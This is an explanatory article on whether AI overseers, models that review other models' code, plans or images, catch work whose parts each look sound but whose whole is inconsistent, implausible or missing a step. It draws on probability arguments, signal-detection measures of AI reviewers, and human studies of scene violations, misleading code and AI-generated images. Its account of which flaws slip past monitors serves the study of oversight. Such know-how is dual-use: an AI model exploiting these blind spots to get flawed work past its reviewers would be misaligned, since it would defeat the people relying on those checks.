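# Can AI overseers catch outputs that are locally flawless but globally implausible?

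## What does "locally flawless but globally implausible" mean?

An AI overseer is a model that judges the output of another system, usually another AI model, and accepts, rejects or flags it. This output may be a change to a program, a plan, a mathematical proof or an image. It is locally flawless but globally implausible when every step, function or object looks fine alone, yet the whole contradicts itself, shows something that rarely happens, or does not do the job. As people read less of the output themselves, it matters more whether AI overseers tend to let such work through.

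People turn to AI overseers mainly because there is too much to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. It argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers showing that time spent reviewing each proposed change rose 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily. A common response is to have a second model review the first one's output. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports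 that a model reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. The paper names over-reliance as a serious risk, since teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Flaws in a part and flaws in the whole

A local flaw is an error in one part of an output, such as a wrong sum or a function that crashes on empty input. An overseer can find it with a local check, which means judging that part while seeing little or none of the rest.

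Global inconsistency is different. Here the parts each pass a local check but cannot all hold together. Three statements about the order of events make the smallest useful example:

- A happened before B.
- B happened before C.
- C happened before A.

Each statement is possible on its own, and any two are possible together. The first two give the order A, B, C, the last two give B, C, A, and the first and third give C, A, B. All three together would put A before itself. Nobody can point to the wrong statement, because dropping any one of them leaves two that are consistent. Abramsky (2020), in *Contextuality*, illustrates the same situation with the Penrose tribar, a drawing of an impossible triangle. A carpenter could build each leg and each joint between two legs, but not the closed figure.

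An overseer that compares parts two at a time can still miss the problem. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that claims can be consistent in every pair but impossible as a whole. Checking larger groups may not help either. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) describes a chain of n equations in which x₁ equals x₂, x₂ equals x₃ and so on, until the last equation makes xₙ the opposite of x₁. Any n − 1 of the equations can hold together, but all n cannot, so an overseer could check every combination short of the full set and find nothing wrong.

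Longer outputs make the problem worse because each statement in an inconsistent set can be more convincing when the set is larger. If N statements cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. Abramsky expresses this as an inequality in which the probabilities of the N statements sum to at most N − 1. If the statements are equally probable, each can have a probability of up to 2/3 when there are three of them and up to .95 when there are twenty.

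Global implausibility covers the cases where the parts can hold together but form a whole that is very unlikely, or unfit for its purpose, given what is known of the world or the task. A fire hydrant in a tidy kitchen is unlikely without being impossible (vision researchers call this a semantic violation, and call an object that breaks physical rules, such as a floating bottle, a syntactic one). For unfitness, suppose that a town library wants to learn whether Sunday opening would attract people who do not use the library now. Its plan has four lines:

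1. Train two more members of staff in May.
2. Open every branch on Sundays from June.
3. Count everyone who comes in on a Sunday until the end of August.
4. Report the total to the town council in September.

The staff could carry out every line, and no two lines conflict. But the library can't answer its question with this plan, because the Sunday count would be the same whether the visitors were newcomers or Saturday regulars who had switched days. Someone would notice this only by comparing the third line with the plan's purpose.

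That mistake is also an omission, because the plan lacks a step that asks Sunday visitors whether they have used the library before. Omissions need a name of their own because an overseer that checks line by line has no line to object to. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for models that check AI-written notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and counted how often a judge scored the note with the error below the one without it, where chance would give .5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was .79 to .94 when the error was something added or altered, and .50 to .63 when it was a fact left out. The two kinds of pair came partly from different rounds of construction, but the gap grew slightly when Fox and colleagues restricted the omissions to one uniformly built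 set.

Their test is harder than the one in *AbsenceBench* (2025), which gave models both the original text and a shortened version and asked what was missing. Even so, models did poorly. The benchmark tested plain deletions, but not omitted reasoning steps or missing evidence, which are closer to what is wrong with the library's plan.

### What the chain rule rules out

Probability theory puts a limit on how an overseer can fall for any of this. Cut an output into parts x₁ to xₙ, and write K for everything relevant that lies outside it, including what the work is for. The chain rule then gives the probability of the whole as a product:

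P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | K) = P(x₁ | K) × P(x₂ | x₁, K) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, K)

Each factor is the probability of one part given K and all the parts before it. Language models generate text this way, one word or fragment at a time, but *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) points out that the equation holds however an output was produced. Any long output has a tiny probability, so it makes sense to compare it with other outputs of the same kind and length.

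If every factor is as large as it usually is in sound work, the product must also be as large as usual, so the whole cannot be unusually improbable.

The contradiction in the three statements about A, B and C appears only when they are judged together. Suppose all six orders of the events are equally likely at the start. Each statement alone has a probability of 1/2, so an overseer that simply multiplied these figures would give the set a probability of 1/8. The chain rule instead uses the probability of each statement given the earlier ones, which gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 0. The last factor is zero because C cannot come before A if A comes before B and B before C. If the statements are reordered, the zero still falls on the last one and the product stays the same. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the fact that the product is the same in any order to the order in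 which a model predicts the words of a text.

So an overseer that passes such work must fail to meet at least one of the conditions. It may not see enough of the work. Trębacz and colleagues report that earlier code reviewers mostly received only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code, and often missed how the change interacted with the rest of the program. It may also lack relevant knowledge. A delivery schedule that sends a lorry over a mountain pass in January looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the pass closes in winter. Or it may have all the information it needs but fail to combine it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models sets of contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places, with nothing hidden, and let them answer that the statements conflicted. GPT-4o did so in 15% of 380 cases, while the reasoning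 model o4-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, did so in 99%. Toy contradictions were thus already easy for the better models of 2025, and the A, B, C example is meant only to define the flaw.

Larger sets can be hard to check even for a careful overseer. He and colleagues construct a chain of claims that works like a row of switches. Each claim is that a switch is in the same position as its neighbour or the opposite one, and the final claim is that the last switch matches the first. The set is consistent only if the number of "opposites" is even. Changing any single claim reverses the verdict, so an overseer that skims even one might as well guess.

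Vaguer claims lead a model to draw on background knowledge, which can help. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate pairs drawn from three claims: that the earth is flat, that it has a blue sky, and that flat planets have red skies. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. In some runs, ChatGPT 4 gave a middling score to the pair about flat planets and a flat earth. In one explanation it noted that the earth would then have a red sky, which contradicts the third claim, even though that claim wasn't part of the pair.

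The chain-rule argument has stricter conditions than it may seem, and real overseers can fail to meet them in less obvious ways. First, each part must be exactly as probable as usual. If each of fifty parts is 90% as probable as it would be in sound work, no single part stands out, yet the whole is about 200 times less probable than it should be (0.9 to the power of 50 is about .005). Second, the probabilities must describe sound work, not just what people tend to write, because the library's four lines are not strange as a piece of ordinary planning. Third, the ending must count as a part. If the library wants to know about new readers, it is improbable that its plan would end there, with no step to find out who the visitors are.

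The argument does not cover oddities such as forty repeated measurements that agree to the last digit. None of the values need be improbable, and their joint probability may even be higher than usual. They look wrong because copying would explain them much better than measuring would. To catch this, an overseer has to compare explanations for the whole set, because a probability computed under one explanation doesn't show whether another fits better.

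### Measuring what an overseer catches

We need two rates to judge how well an overseer detects bad work. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. We also need the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that it flags by mistake, because an overseer that rejected everything would miss nothing.

Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, set to high effort, review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but by stricter standards 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The model rejected 30 of the wrong changes (a hit rate of .55) and 2 of the correct ones (a false-alarm rate of .06).

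Signal detection theory turns such a pair into two quantities with different meanings. In the account given by Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, an observer reduces each item to a single amount of evidence, here evidence that something is wrong, and says "flawed" when the amount exceeds a threshold. Sound items produce a bell curve of evidence and flawed items produce another, further along the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the standard formulas for language models, with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

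d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that .5 becomes 0. For the Django reviews, z(.55) is about 0.13 and z(.06) is about −1.55. That gives d′ = 0.13 + 1.55, or about 1.7, and c = −½ × (0.13 − 1.55), or about 0.7. A d′ of zero would mean the overseer could not tell good patches from bad. The positive c means it was reluctant to reject patches. With the same sensitivity and a threshold at the midpoint (c = 0), it would have caught about 80% of the wrong patches and rejected about 20% of the correct ones.

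These figures are rough. Two false alarms among 35 correct patches are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%, and that uncertainty alone puts d′ between about 1.0 and 2.3. Some of the apparent misses may also have been fair decisions, since Shen and colleagues found that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this assumption can't be tested with yes-or-no verdicts, and that when it is false, d′ will shift with the observer's willingness to say "flawed".

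Accuracy alone may not show whether an overseer has poor sensitivity or a badly placed threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, and varied how much the recommending assistant said about its own checking. The overseers' accuracy fell from .80 with the barest version to .70 with the most elaborate, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. They still caught nearly every error, but rejected 60% of sound recommendations, up from 39%. These overseers needed a different threshold rather than a more capable model, which is the natural remedy for low sensitivity.

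Dong and colleagues add that a criterion estimated in this way depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so values of c from different benchmarks can't be compared. Within one benchmark, an overseer with the failure discussed here would have a lower d′ for global flaws than for local ones. An overseer that misses 45% of every kind of flawed work is weak in general and doesn't show this specific failure. If both kinds of flawed item share one set of sound items, the false-alarm rate is the same for both, and the difference in d′ comes entirely from the hit rates.

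## How do people detect things that do not fit a scene?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown people pictures in which every object looks right on its own but one does not belong in the scene. They have measured whether people recognise that object, how soon they look at it, and whether they say that something is wrong. These measures can give different results, which makes the experiments useful for thinking about AI overseers. An overseer might correctly recognise the odd part of an output and still accept the whole.

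### Recognising an object and noticing that it is wrong

*Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982) proposes that five relations distinguish a coherent scene from a collection of unrelated objects. Objects rest on surfaces (support) and hide what is behind them (interposition). They occur in some scenes and not others (probability), in certain places within those scenes (position), and at a familiar size relative to their neighbours (size).

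They called support and interposition syntactic, because a viewer could tell that something hangs in the air without knowing what it is. They called probability, position and size semantic, because judging these requires knowing what the object is. Both terms come from linguistics, where "he smiled the baby" breaks a rule of grammar and "the angry napkin" is grammatical but makes no sense. On a view common at the time, the visual system works out surfaces and depth first, then identifies objects, and only then registers how they relate to each other. If that were right, people would detect semantic violations too late for the violations to affect how easily they identify an object.

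To test this, Biederman and colleagues composed 247 line drawings from 17 backgrounds and 42 objects. The violations were obvious given enough time to look, and two judges gave them an average rating of about 9 out of 10. On each trial, one of 96 students read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds, which is too short to move the eyes. A dot then marked one position, and the student said whether the named object had been there. The right answer was yes on half of the trials.

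Students missed the named object 24.9% of the time when it was in a normal position and 45.0% of the time when it broke at least one relation. False alarms also rose, by 2.7 percentage points. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.62 with no violation to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. Correct answers took about a second, and they took 31 milliseconds longer when the object broke a relation. The real delay was probably larger, because that comparison leaves out 36 drawings, all with violations, that too few students got right.

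The results below are for single violations and are corrected for how large, central and well camouflaged each object was. Here d′ measures how well students could tell whether the named object was there, not whether they noticed the violation.

| Relation broken | Example | d′ for identifying the object | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 | .16 |
| Interposition | The building behind shows through the hydrant | 1.77 | .13 |
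| Probability | The hydrant is in a kitchen | 1.42 | .15 |
| Support | The hydrant floats | 1.24 | .16 |
| Position | The hydrant is on top of a mailbox | 1.05 | .17 |
| Size | The hydrant is larger than a building | 0.61 | .27 |

Physical violations made an object no harder to identify than semantic ones did, and interposition violations did not make it harder at all. The violations ranked in a similar order by response time. Other objects in the same drawing were unaffected, so a hydrant on the pavement was as easy to identify with a sofa floating over the street as without it. Biederman and colleagues concluded that students had understood the scene correctly, and that this understanding either made the object that did not fit harder to identify or did not help them identify it.

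None of this shows that students noticed anything wrong. Someone who failed to recognise a hydrant in a kitchen may have thought the kitchen was ordinary. A second experiment therefore tested directly whether people could detect the violations. The 48 participants read the object's name and saw the dot before the drawing appeared, so they knew what to judge and where to look. They then classified the object as "normal" or a "violation". They caught 88% of the violations and wrongly objected to 10.3% of the normal objects, which gives a d′ of about 2.4 and a criterion close to zero.

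Extra violations generally made an object harder to identify in the first experiment, but easier and quicker to reject in the second. Interposition violations did not impair identification, and they were the ones people most often failed to notice. The second experiment's task is closer to an overseer's, but people achieved its hit rates with a good deal of help, including a dot that marked the object to judge. The reviewer of a long patch has no such marker for a suspicious line.

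*Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* recounts that Hollingworth and Henderson questioned whether the first experiment measured perception at all. They argued that the name creates an expectation, so a person who reads "fire hydrant" and then sees a kitchen will lean towards "no", whatever was at the dot. Students in the original experiment did show this lean, giving fewer false alarms for an unlikely name, such as "truck" in a kitchen, than for a likely one, such as "frying pan". Hollingworth and Henderson also objected that the original analysis pooled false alarms from both kinds of trial, which exaggerates sensitivity to objects that fit and understates it for objects that do not. In their view, context changes people's answers but does not affect recognition.

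This objection is strongest for probability violations. A hydrant is a sensible thing to expect in a street, so its name gives people no reason to say a floating or gigantic one is absent, yet violations of support, position and size all impaired performance more than probability violations did. The second experiment has a related weakness. The named object was always present, so a person could read "fire hydrant", see a kitchen and press "violation" without having seen the hydrant. But this shortcut can't explain much of the result, because it would not have worked for position violations, and people detected those at least as well as probability violations.

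### Where the line between semantic and syntactic runs

Melissa Võ and her colleagues later defined semantics and syntax differently. *Attention and schema violations of real world scenes differentially modulate time perception* describes both versions. In the newer one, semantics concerns whether an object fits the overall meaning of the scene, and syntax concerns whether it is where one would expect it. Kallmayer, Schnellen and Võ, in *Predicting Perception of Scene Consistencies Using Graph Representations of Scene Grammar*, shorten this to "what" and "where". Biederman and colleagues counted a hydrant on top of a mailbox as a semantic violation, since a viewer has to know what a hydrant is to find it odd. Under the newer definition it is syntactic, because hydrants belong in streets but not on mailboxes. Size violations, which impaired performance more than any other single violation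 in 1982, have no obvious place in the newer scheme.

Syntactic violations in this sense can be mild or extreme. A toothbrush lying in the sink is in the wrong place but physically possible, while one hovering above the sink is physically impossible.

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity support treating these cases differently. In reading studies, a word whose meaning does not fit tends to produce a negative wave about 400 milliseconds after it appears, called the N400. A grammatical error tends to produce a positive wave at about 600 milliseconds, called the P600. Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *Differential Electrophysiological Signatures of Semantic and Syntactic Scene Processing*, looked for the same responses to scenes. Objects that did not suit the scene produced a negative wave in the range of the N400 and the slightly earlier N300. Mildly misplaced objects produced a late positive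 wave resembling the P600. Objects in impossible positions, such as a hovering beer bottle, affected the N300 but produced no P600.

Researchers often interpret the P600 as a sign that a reader is reanalysing or repairing a sentence, which may explain why it was missing for floating objects. A viewer can mentally put a misplaced toothbrush back in its cup but has no such repair for a hovering bottle. Võ and Wolfe concluded that people process impossible placements categorically differently from misplacements they can resolve. If so, a test that groups floating and misplaced objects together as "syntactic" would average results from two different processes.

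But the P600 isn't specific to syntax. It has also appeared after violations of meaning, as Schacht, Sommer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Differential Task Effects on N400 and P600*. They repeated an earlier sentence experiment but asked readers about individual words instead of whether the sentence was correct. The usual P600 disappeared, while a somewhat smaller N400 remained. Late responses to odd objects in scenes also vary with the task, according to *Semantic object processing is modulated by prior scene context*. So the absence of a P600 doesn't prove that a person failed to notice an error, because it may only mean that the person wasn't asked to judge correctness.

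SCEGRAM, a public set of photographs, follows the newer classification. Its makers photographed 62 indoor scenes in private homes, each in six versions. For one bathroom the versions are:

| | Usual place | Wrong but possible place | Impossible place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet paper (belongs) | On its holder | On the toilet lid | Hovering above the toilet |
| Cup (does not belong) | On the paper holder | On the toilet lid | Hovering above the toilet |

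A kitchen scene uses the same two objects with their roles reversed, so the cup belongs there and the toilet paper doesn't. Each object therefore appears in all six conditions across the two rooms. If people respond differently to the cup in the bathroom, this can't be because cups are unusually bright or interesting. The makers hung the hovering objects from transparent cord to avoid the traces that editing software can leave. They also checked that colour, contrast and similar features did not make objects stand out more in one condition than in another, and photographed every version again without the object.

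The result is close to a set of matched pairs, which are test items that differ only in the change that makes one of them flawed. People may still disagree about the flaw. When 12 people rated the photographs for consistency, they found every kind of violation less consistent than the normal version, and semantic violations the least consistent. But they did not rate hovering objects as significantly worse than misplaced ones. Physical impossibility evidently did not make a picture look wrong to everyone, since some people did not mind a hovering object as long as it suited the room, and one imagined a hand holding it up.

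### Do odd objects attract the eye?

In a full-sized scene, people see fine detail only near the point where they are looking. They find an odd object quickly if it attracts the eye from a distance. Otherwise, they have to come across it as they look around. In 1978, Loftus and Mackworth reported that people looked sooner at an object that did not belong, such as an octopus in a farmyard, than at one that did.

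Võ and Henderson (2009), in *Does gravity matter?*, found no such effect. They made four versions of each of 20 computer-generated scenes. In the kitchen scene, either a pot or a printer stood on the stove or floated above it. In the first experiment, 24 students had 15 seconds to memorise each scene. On average, they first looked at objects that did not belong after 4.1 seconds and at objects that did after 3.8 seconds. The times were 3.9 seconds for floating objects and 4.0 seconds for resting ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a second experiment, another 24 students searched for a named object as fast as they could, and again they were no faster to find odd objects.

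Once people looked at an object, they looked longer if it was odd. In the memory experiment, the first visit to an object lasted 798 milliseconds if it did not belong in the scene and 586 if it did, and 806 milliseconds if it floated and 577 if it rested on something. The two effects were not additive. People looked longer at a printer than at a pot when each stood on the stove, but not when each floated. Võ and Henderson suggest that floating objects are more surprising because people sometimes see out-of-place objects but almost never see floating ones. Whatever the reason, a second flaw may have no measurable effect on behaviour when a more glaring one is present.

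They also suggest why other experiments disagreed. The farmyard drawings contained few objects, so an octopus could easily stand out. Some later experimenters pasted objects into photographs, which can leave a shadow that doesn't match. In one such set, the objects were also among the most visually striking parts of the picture, unlike those of Võ and Henderson.

Better pictures have not settled whether an object's meaning can attract attention before the eyes reach it. *The Changing Landscape*, a review from 2019, describes the results as mixed. *Extrafoveal attentional capture by object semantics* argues that meaning can attract attention this early. *Extra-foveal Processing of Object Semantics Guides Early Overt Attention During Visual Search* found early effects of meaning with arrays of separate objects, but it calls the evidence from natural scenes much more controversial. It also cites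 a study by Coco, Nuthmann and Dimigen in which brain activity responded to an odd object while people were still looking at the previous spot. *To Grasp the World at a Glance* describes the opposing account, in which people come across the odd object during ordinary scanning and then have trouble looking away.

*Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements, but not in the way predicted* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 20 people looked freely at 36 SCEGRAM scenes, with and without an object that did not belong, for seven seconds each. On average, people needed 5.03 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) to reach the odd object and 5.97 to reach the normal one. The difference of about one fixation is statistically clear. It most likely means that being out of place draws the eyes to an object slightly sooner in some scenes, but not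 immediately.

When people are asked to spot inconsistencies, they look at an object much more if it doesn't fit the scene. Bayat, Koh and colleagues, in *Scene Grammar in Human and Machine Recognition of Objects and Scenes* (2018), showed 20 viewers 124 SCEGRAM images for five seconds each. Half were normal and half contained an extreme violation, such as a kitchen sponge floating in a bedroom. After each image, the viewers said whether anything was inconsistent, and a tone signalled whether they were right. On average, 31.5% of fixations fell on the target object when it was inconsistent, against 11.3% when it was consistent. A simple classifier using only the share of fixations on the object sorted the images into normal and inconsistent with 86% accuracy. The inconsistent objects were somewhat larger, but this does not seem to explain the difference in fixations, since the classifier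 was still 81% accurate after Bayat and colleagues removed images with large or central objects.

They report neither the accuracy of the viewers' own answers nor a false-alarm rate. The eye movements show that people found the objects worth inspecting, but not that they called the scenes inconsistent. That leaves Biederman's second experiment as the clearest measurement of people judging violations in scenes, even though the participants were told where to look.

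### What a long look means

People look longer at odd objects in a scene, but Pedziwiatr and colleagues found that they don't rate them as more meaningful than ordinary ones. The researchers asked 162 people to rate how "meaningful" small circular patches of each SCEGRAM scene were, on a scale from 1 to 6, with the full picture shown next to each patch. Patches with odd objects did not score higher. This counts against the proposal, made in some form by several researchers, that people look longer at an odd object because it carries more meaning and can tell them more about the scene.

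A follow-up with carefully chosen patches and 122 raters after exclusions found a small difference in the other direction. Patches with odd objects scored 0.21 points lower than patches with normal ones (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.28). Raters disagreed more about the odd objects than about the normal ones, and some found the odd ones more meaningful.

Pedziwiatr and colleagues caution that the experiment is better evidence against this way of measuring meaning than against every theory in which meaning guides the eyes. The instructions told raters to judge how "informative or recognizable" a patch was, and a shoe on a bathroom sink may be very informative but hard to recognise. Raters who thought they were looking at crime scenes would probably have given the shoe a high score.

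It does leave room for the simpler explanation that odd objects take more work to identify. This would fit the misses in Biederman's first experiment. *Crossmodal Semantic Congruence Interacts with Object Contextual Consistency in Complex Visual Scenes* describes a result by Ortiz-Tudela and colleagues that would also fit, in which people detected objects that did not suit the scene more quickly but made more errors in identifying them. Likewise, if an overseer spends extra time on part of an output, such as by returning several times to one function, this may show only that the part was hard to process, not that the overseer judged it to be wrong.

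### What carries over to text and code

The distinction between recognising, inspecting and objecting applies well to AI overseers. An experimenter can ask an overseer to describe a suspicious step, to say whether that step fits, or to review the whole output without a hint, and should expect different results from each. SCEGRAM's paired design can also be applied directly, by using a step that is out of place in one plan as the correct step in another, so that an overseer can't succeed by learning that certain steps look suspicious.

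The flaws in scene studies are less similar to the flaws an AI overseer must catch. A viewer can point to the object that does not fit a scene, but none of the three conflicting statements about A, B and C is out of place on its own. Omissions differ even more. SCEGRAM includes photographs with the object removed as controls, because nothing is wrong with a bathroom that has no cup, whereas a plan that lacks a necessary step is flawed.

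Programmers respond to some anomalies in code much as readers respond to anomalies in sentences. Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations*, recorded brain activity from 45 people while they read lines of Python one item at a time. Invalid syntax produced a P600, which was stronger in more expert programmers. Implausible meaning produced an N400 at all skill levels.

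But neither violation resembles the errors that an overseer most needs to catch. Python won't run a line with invalid syntax. The violations of meaning depended on the everyday associations of variable names, which have little or no bearing on what the code does, so a line with an odd name may work perfectly and a harmful change can have sensible names throughout. Kuo and Prat acknowledge that they did not test violations specific to code, such as replacing one function with a related but wrong one.

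Bergum, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, also criticise showing one item at a time, because programmers don't read in a straight line and some items take far more working out than others. The researchers instead showed whole snippets to 24 people and used eye tracking to find when each person first looked at the critical part. Some snippets contained valid code that tends to mislead people, such as an "else" indented so that it seems to belong to the wrong "if". Others did the same thing more clearly. The misleading code produced a positive wave towards the front of the head, similar to one that follows an unexpected but plausible word, rather than an N400 or a P600.

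People worked out the correct result for 88% of the clear snippets and 70% of the misleading ones, but they rated 86% of the clear snippets and 82% of the misleading ones as easy. Their accuracy fell much more than their sense of ease, which suggests that many of them did not know they had been misled. The snippets were not faulty, so this is evidence about misunderstanding code rather than failing to catch a bug. Still, reading misleading code is closer to a reviewer's task than seeing a hydrant in a kitchen is. The brain response also does not match either of the two classic responses.

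The distinction between semantic and syntactic violations has no agreed counterpart outside scenes. One could try to base one on "what" and "where", so that a step from another task would be a semantic violation and a necessary step in the wrong place would be a syntactic one. Suppose a program deletes a customer's records and then tries to back them up. Both steps belong in the program and only their order is wrong, so the error would be syntactic, like a toothbrush in the sink. But a programmer would call it semantic, because the code is valid and does the wrong thing.

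## What do people miss when every part looks right?

People caught most of the violations in Biederman's scenes when they knew which object to judge. They do much worse when the flaw is a mismatch between parts that each look normal. A benchmark for AI overseers that relies on human judgement may therefore label outputs as sound when they contain errors that people commonly miss.

### Light, shadow and scale

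In a sunlit street, light falls on every object from the same direction. An object lit from the wrong side still looks ordinary by itself, so a viewer can find the error only by comparing it with other objects. Enns and Rensink (1990) showed that people quickly spot one differently lit cube among otherwise identical cubes facing the same way, where the odd cube has a different pattern of light and dark sides. In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (2001; journal version 2005), Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha turned the cubes to face different ways, and the odd one became hard to find. Viewers then had to work out where the light came from for each cube and compare the answers. People were also insensitive to false lighting in edited photographs. Ostrovsky and colleagues concluded that the visual system estimates the direction of light locally but does not check that the estimates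 agree across the scene.

Shadows allow an exact check. A line from the tip of a lamppost's shadow through the tip of the lamppost leads to the light source, and the lines for all the objects in a picture must meet at one point. In an online experiment with computer-generated city scenes, 102 people judged, with no time limit, whether a highlighted lamppost's shadow was consistent with the others. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows but caught only 46% of the false ones, with an average d′ of 0.41, far below the 2.4 or so of Biederman's participants. In a related experiment, 114 people scrolled through 11 versions of each scene to find the one with the correct shadow. They chose it 25% of the time, against 9% by chance, and came within one step of it 55% of the time.

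Reflections follow a similar geometric rule. When a street sign's reflection was off by about 1 degree, people could not tell it from a correct one (d′ = −0.01). With errors of about 2.4 and 3.5 degrees, in scenes where the geometry was also easier to use, d′ rose to 0.46 and 0.91. People seem to judge shadows and reflections by rough appearance, which works only when the error is large. Farid and Bravo found the same pattern in 2010, when people caught nearly all the false shadows that ran in opposite directions but were close to chance on subtler ones. The weakness has now appeared in several sets of images.

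*Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) used edited photographs instead. According to Live Science's *Duped by Photoshop*, people recognised about 60% of the photographs with altered shadows as fakes, but pinpointed the problem in fewer than 40%. People may have guessed some of the correct verdicts, which would explain why they could not say what was wrong in those cases.

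People may fail to see an object at all when it is the wrong size. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, gave 60 people one second to search each of 42 computer-generated scenes for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. In a third of the scenes that contained the object, it was three to four times too large. Sensitivity fell from 2.09 for normal objects to 1.68 for giant ones. Even when people looked directly at the object, they missed it 24% of the time if it was giant and 12% if it was normal. When the whole scene was enlarged along with the object, people found it almost every time, so its size alone did not explain the misses. People also missed fewer giant objects towards the end of the experiment, once they had seen several.

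Eckstein and colleagues ran three neural networks that locate objects in images on some of the same scenes and on 31 others. The networks rated giant objects at least as likely to be present as normal-sized ones. But one network gave a probability of .5 that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times larger than the hand. People rarely made such mistakes. Eckstein and colleagues argue that ignoring anything of the wrong size saves people time but makes them miss the occasional giant toothbrush. The networks avoided such misses because they made little use of expected size. An overseer that worked this way would recognise a giant toothbrush but would not notice that its size was wrong.

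The result fits Biederman's finding that the wrong size makes an object hard to identify. *Object-selective cortex incorporates predictions from scene context to aid object recognition* reports that people recognise objects more easily when their sizes suit the scene, and that most of this advantage disappears without the scene. In a brain-imaging study by Welbourne, Eckstein and others, wrongly scaled objects produced weaker activity in regions involved in scene processing and attention. Both studies support the explanation, but neither repeats the search experiment.

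### Which flaws people spot in AI-generated photographs

Image generators produce errors that no experimenter planned. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) had 50,444 website visitors judge whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The main set contained 149 photographs and 450 realistic pictures made with generators from 2024, and visitors were right about three quarters of the time on both. The researchers then listed the flaws in the 218 AI-generated pictures that visitors had identified correctly less than 80% of the time, and compared them with the flaws that visitors mentioned in comments.

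| Kind of flaw | Example | Share of the 218 pictures | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | A guitar with slack strings | 59% | 21% |
| Anatomical | A hand with an extra finger | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin | 39% | 30% |
| Physical | Shadows in conflicting directions | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimsuits at a funeral | 6% | 4% |

People evidently comment more on bodies than on whether things would work. But the table probably exaggerates the difference, because the comments covered all the pictures, including ones that were too easy to be among the 218 because the hands were glaringly bad. GPT-3.5 sorted the comments, and no person checked each one.

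The effect of viewing time is better evidence that functional flaws are easy to overlook. After one second, people correctly identified 55% of the pictures with functional flaws, compared with 59% for anatomical flaws and 60% for stylistic ones. Unlimited time improved accuracy by 18% for functional flaws and by 11% for each of the other two kinds. Averaged across all viewing times, though, accuracy was 64% to 65% for all three. The swimsuits at a funeral, a sociocultural flaw, come closest to global implausibility as defined earlier, but only 12 of the 218 pictures had flaws of that kind, which is too few to say how well people detect them.

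People also look for flaws mainly in the human figures in a picture. In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) asked 100 participants to point to signs of AI generation in 52 pictures. Participants pointed to a person about 70% of the time, usually to the face or hands, and paid less attention to the background when someone was in front of it. Every picture was AI-generated and participants had to point somewhere, so the study shows where people look for flaws but not how many they miss.

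In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 29 participants inspected 600 AI-generated images and could report flaws in the picture as a whole. They made 18,906 reports, of which 6,626 were "global". That category included violations of common sense, such as heavy winter clothes on a summer beach, but it also included an artificial visual style and images with too many defects to mark one by one, so the total does not show how often people notice that a scene makes no sense.

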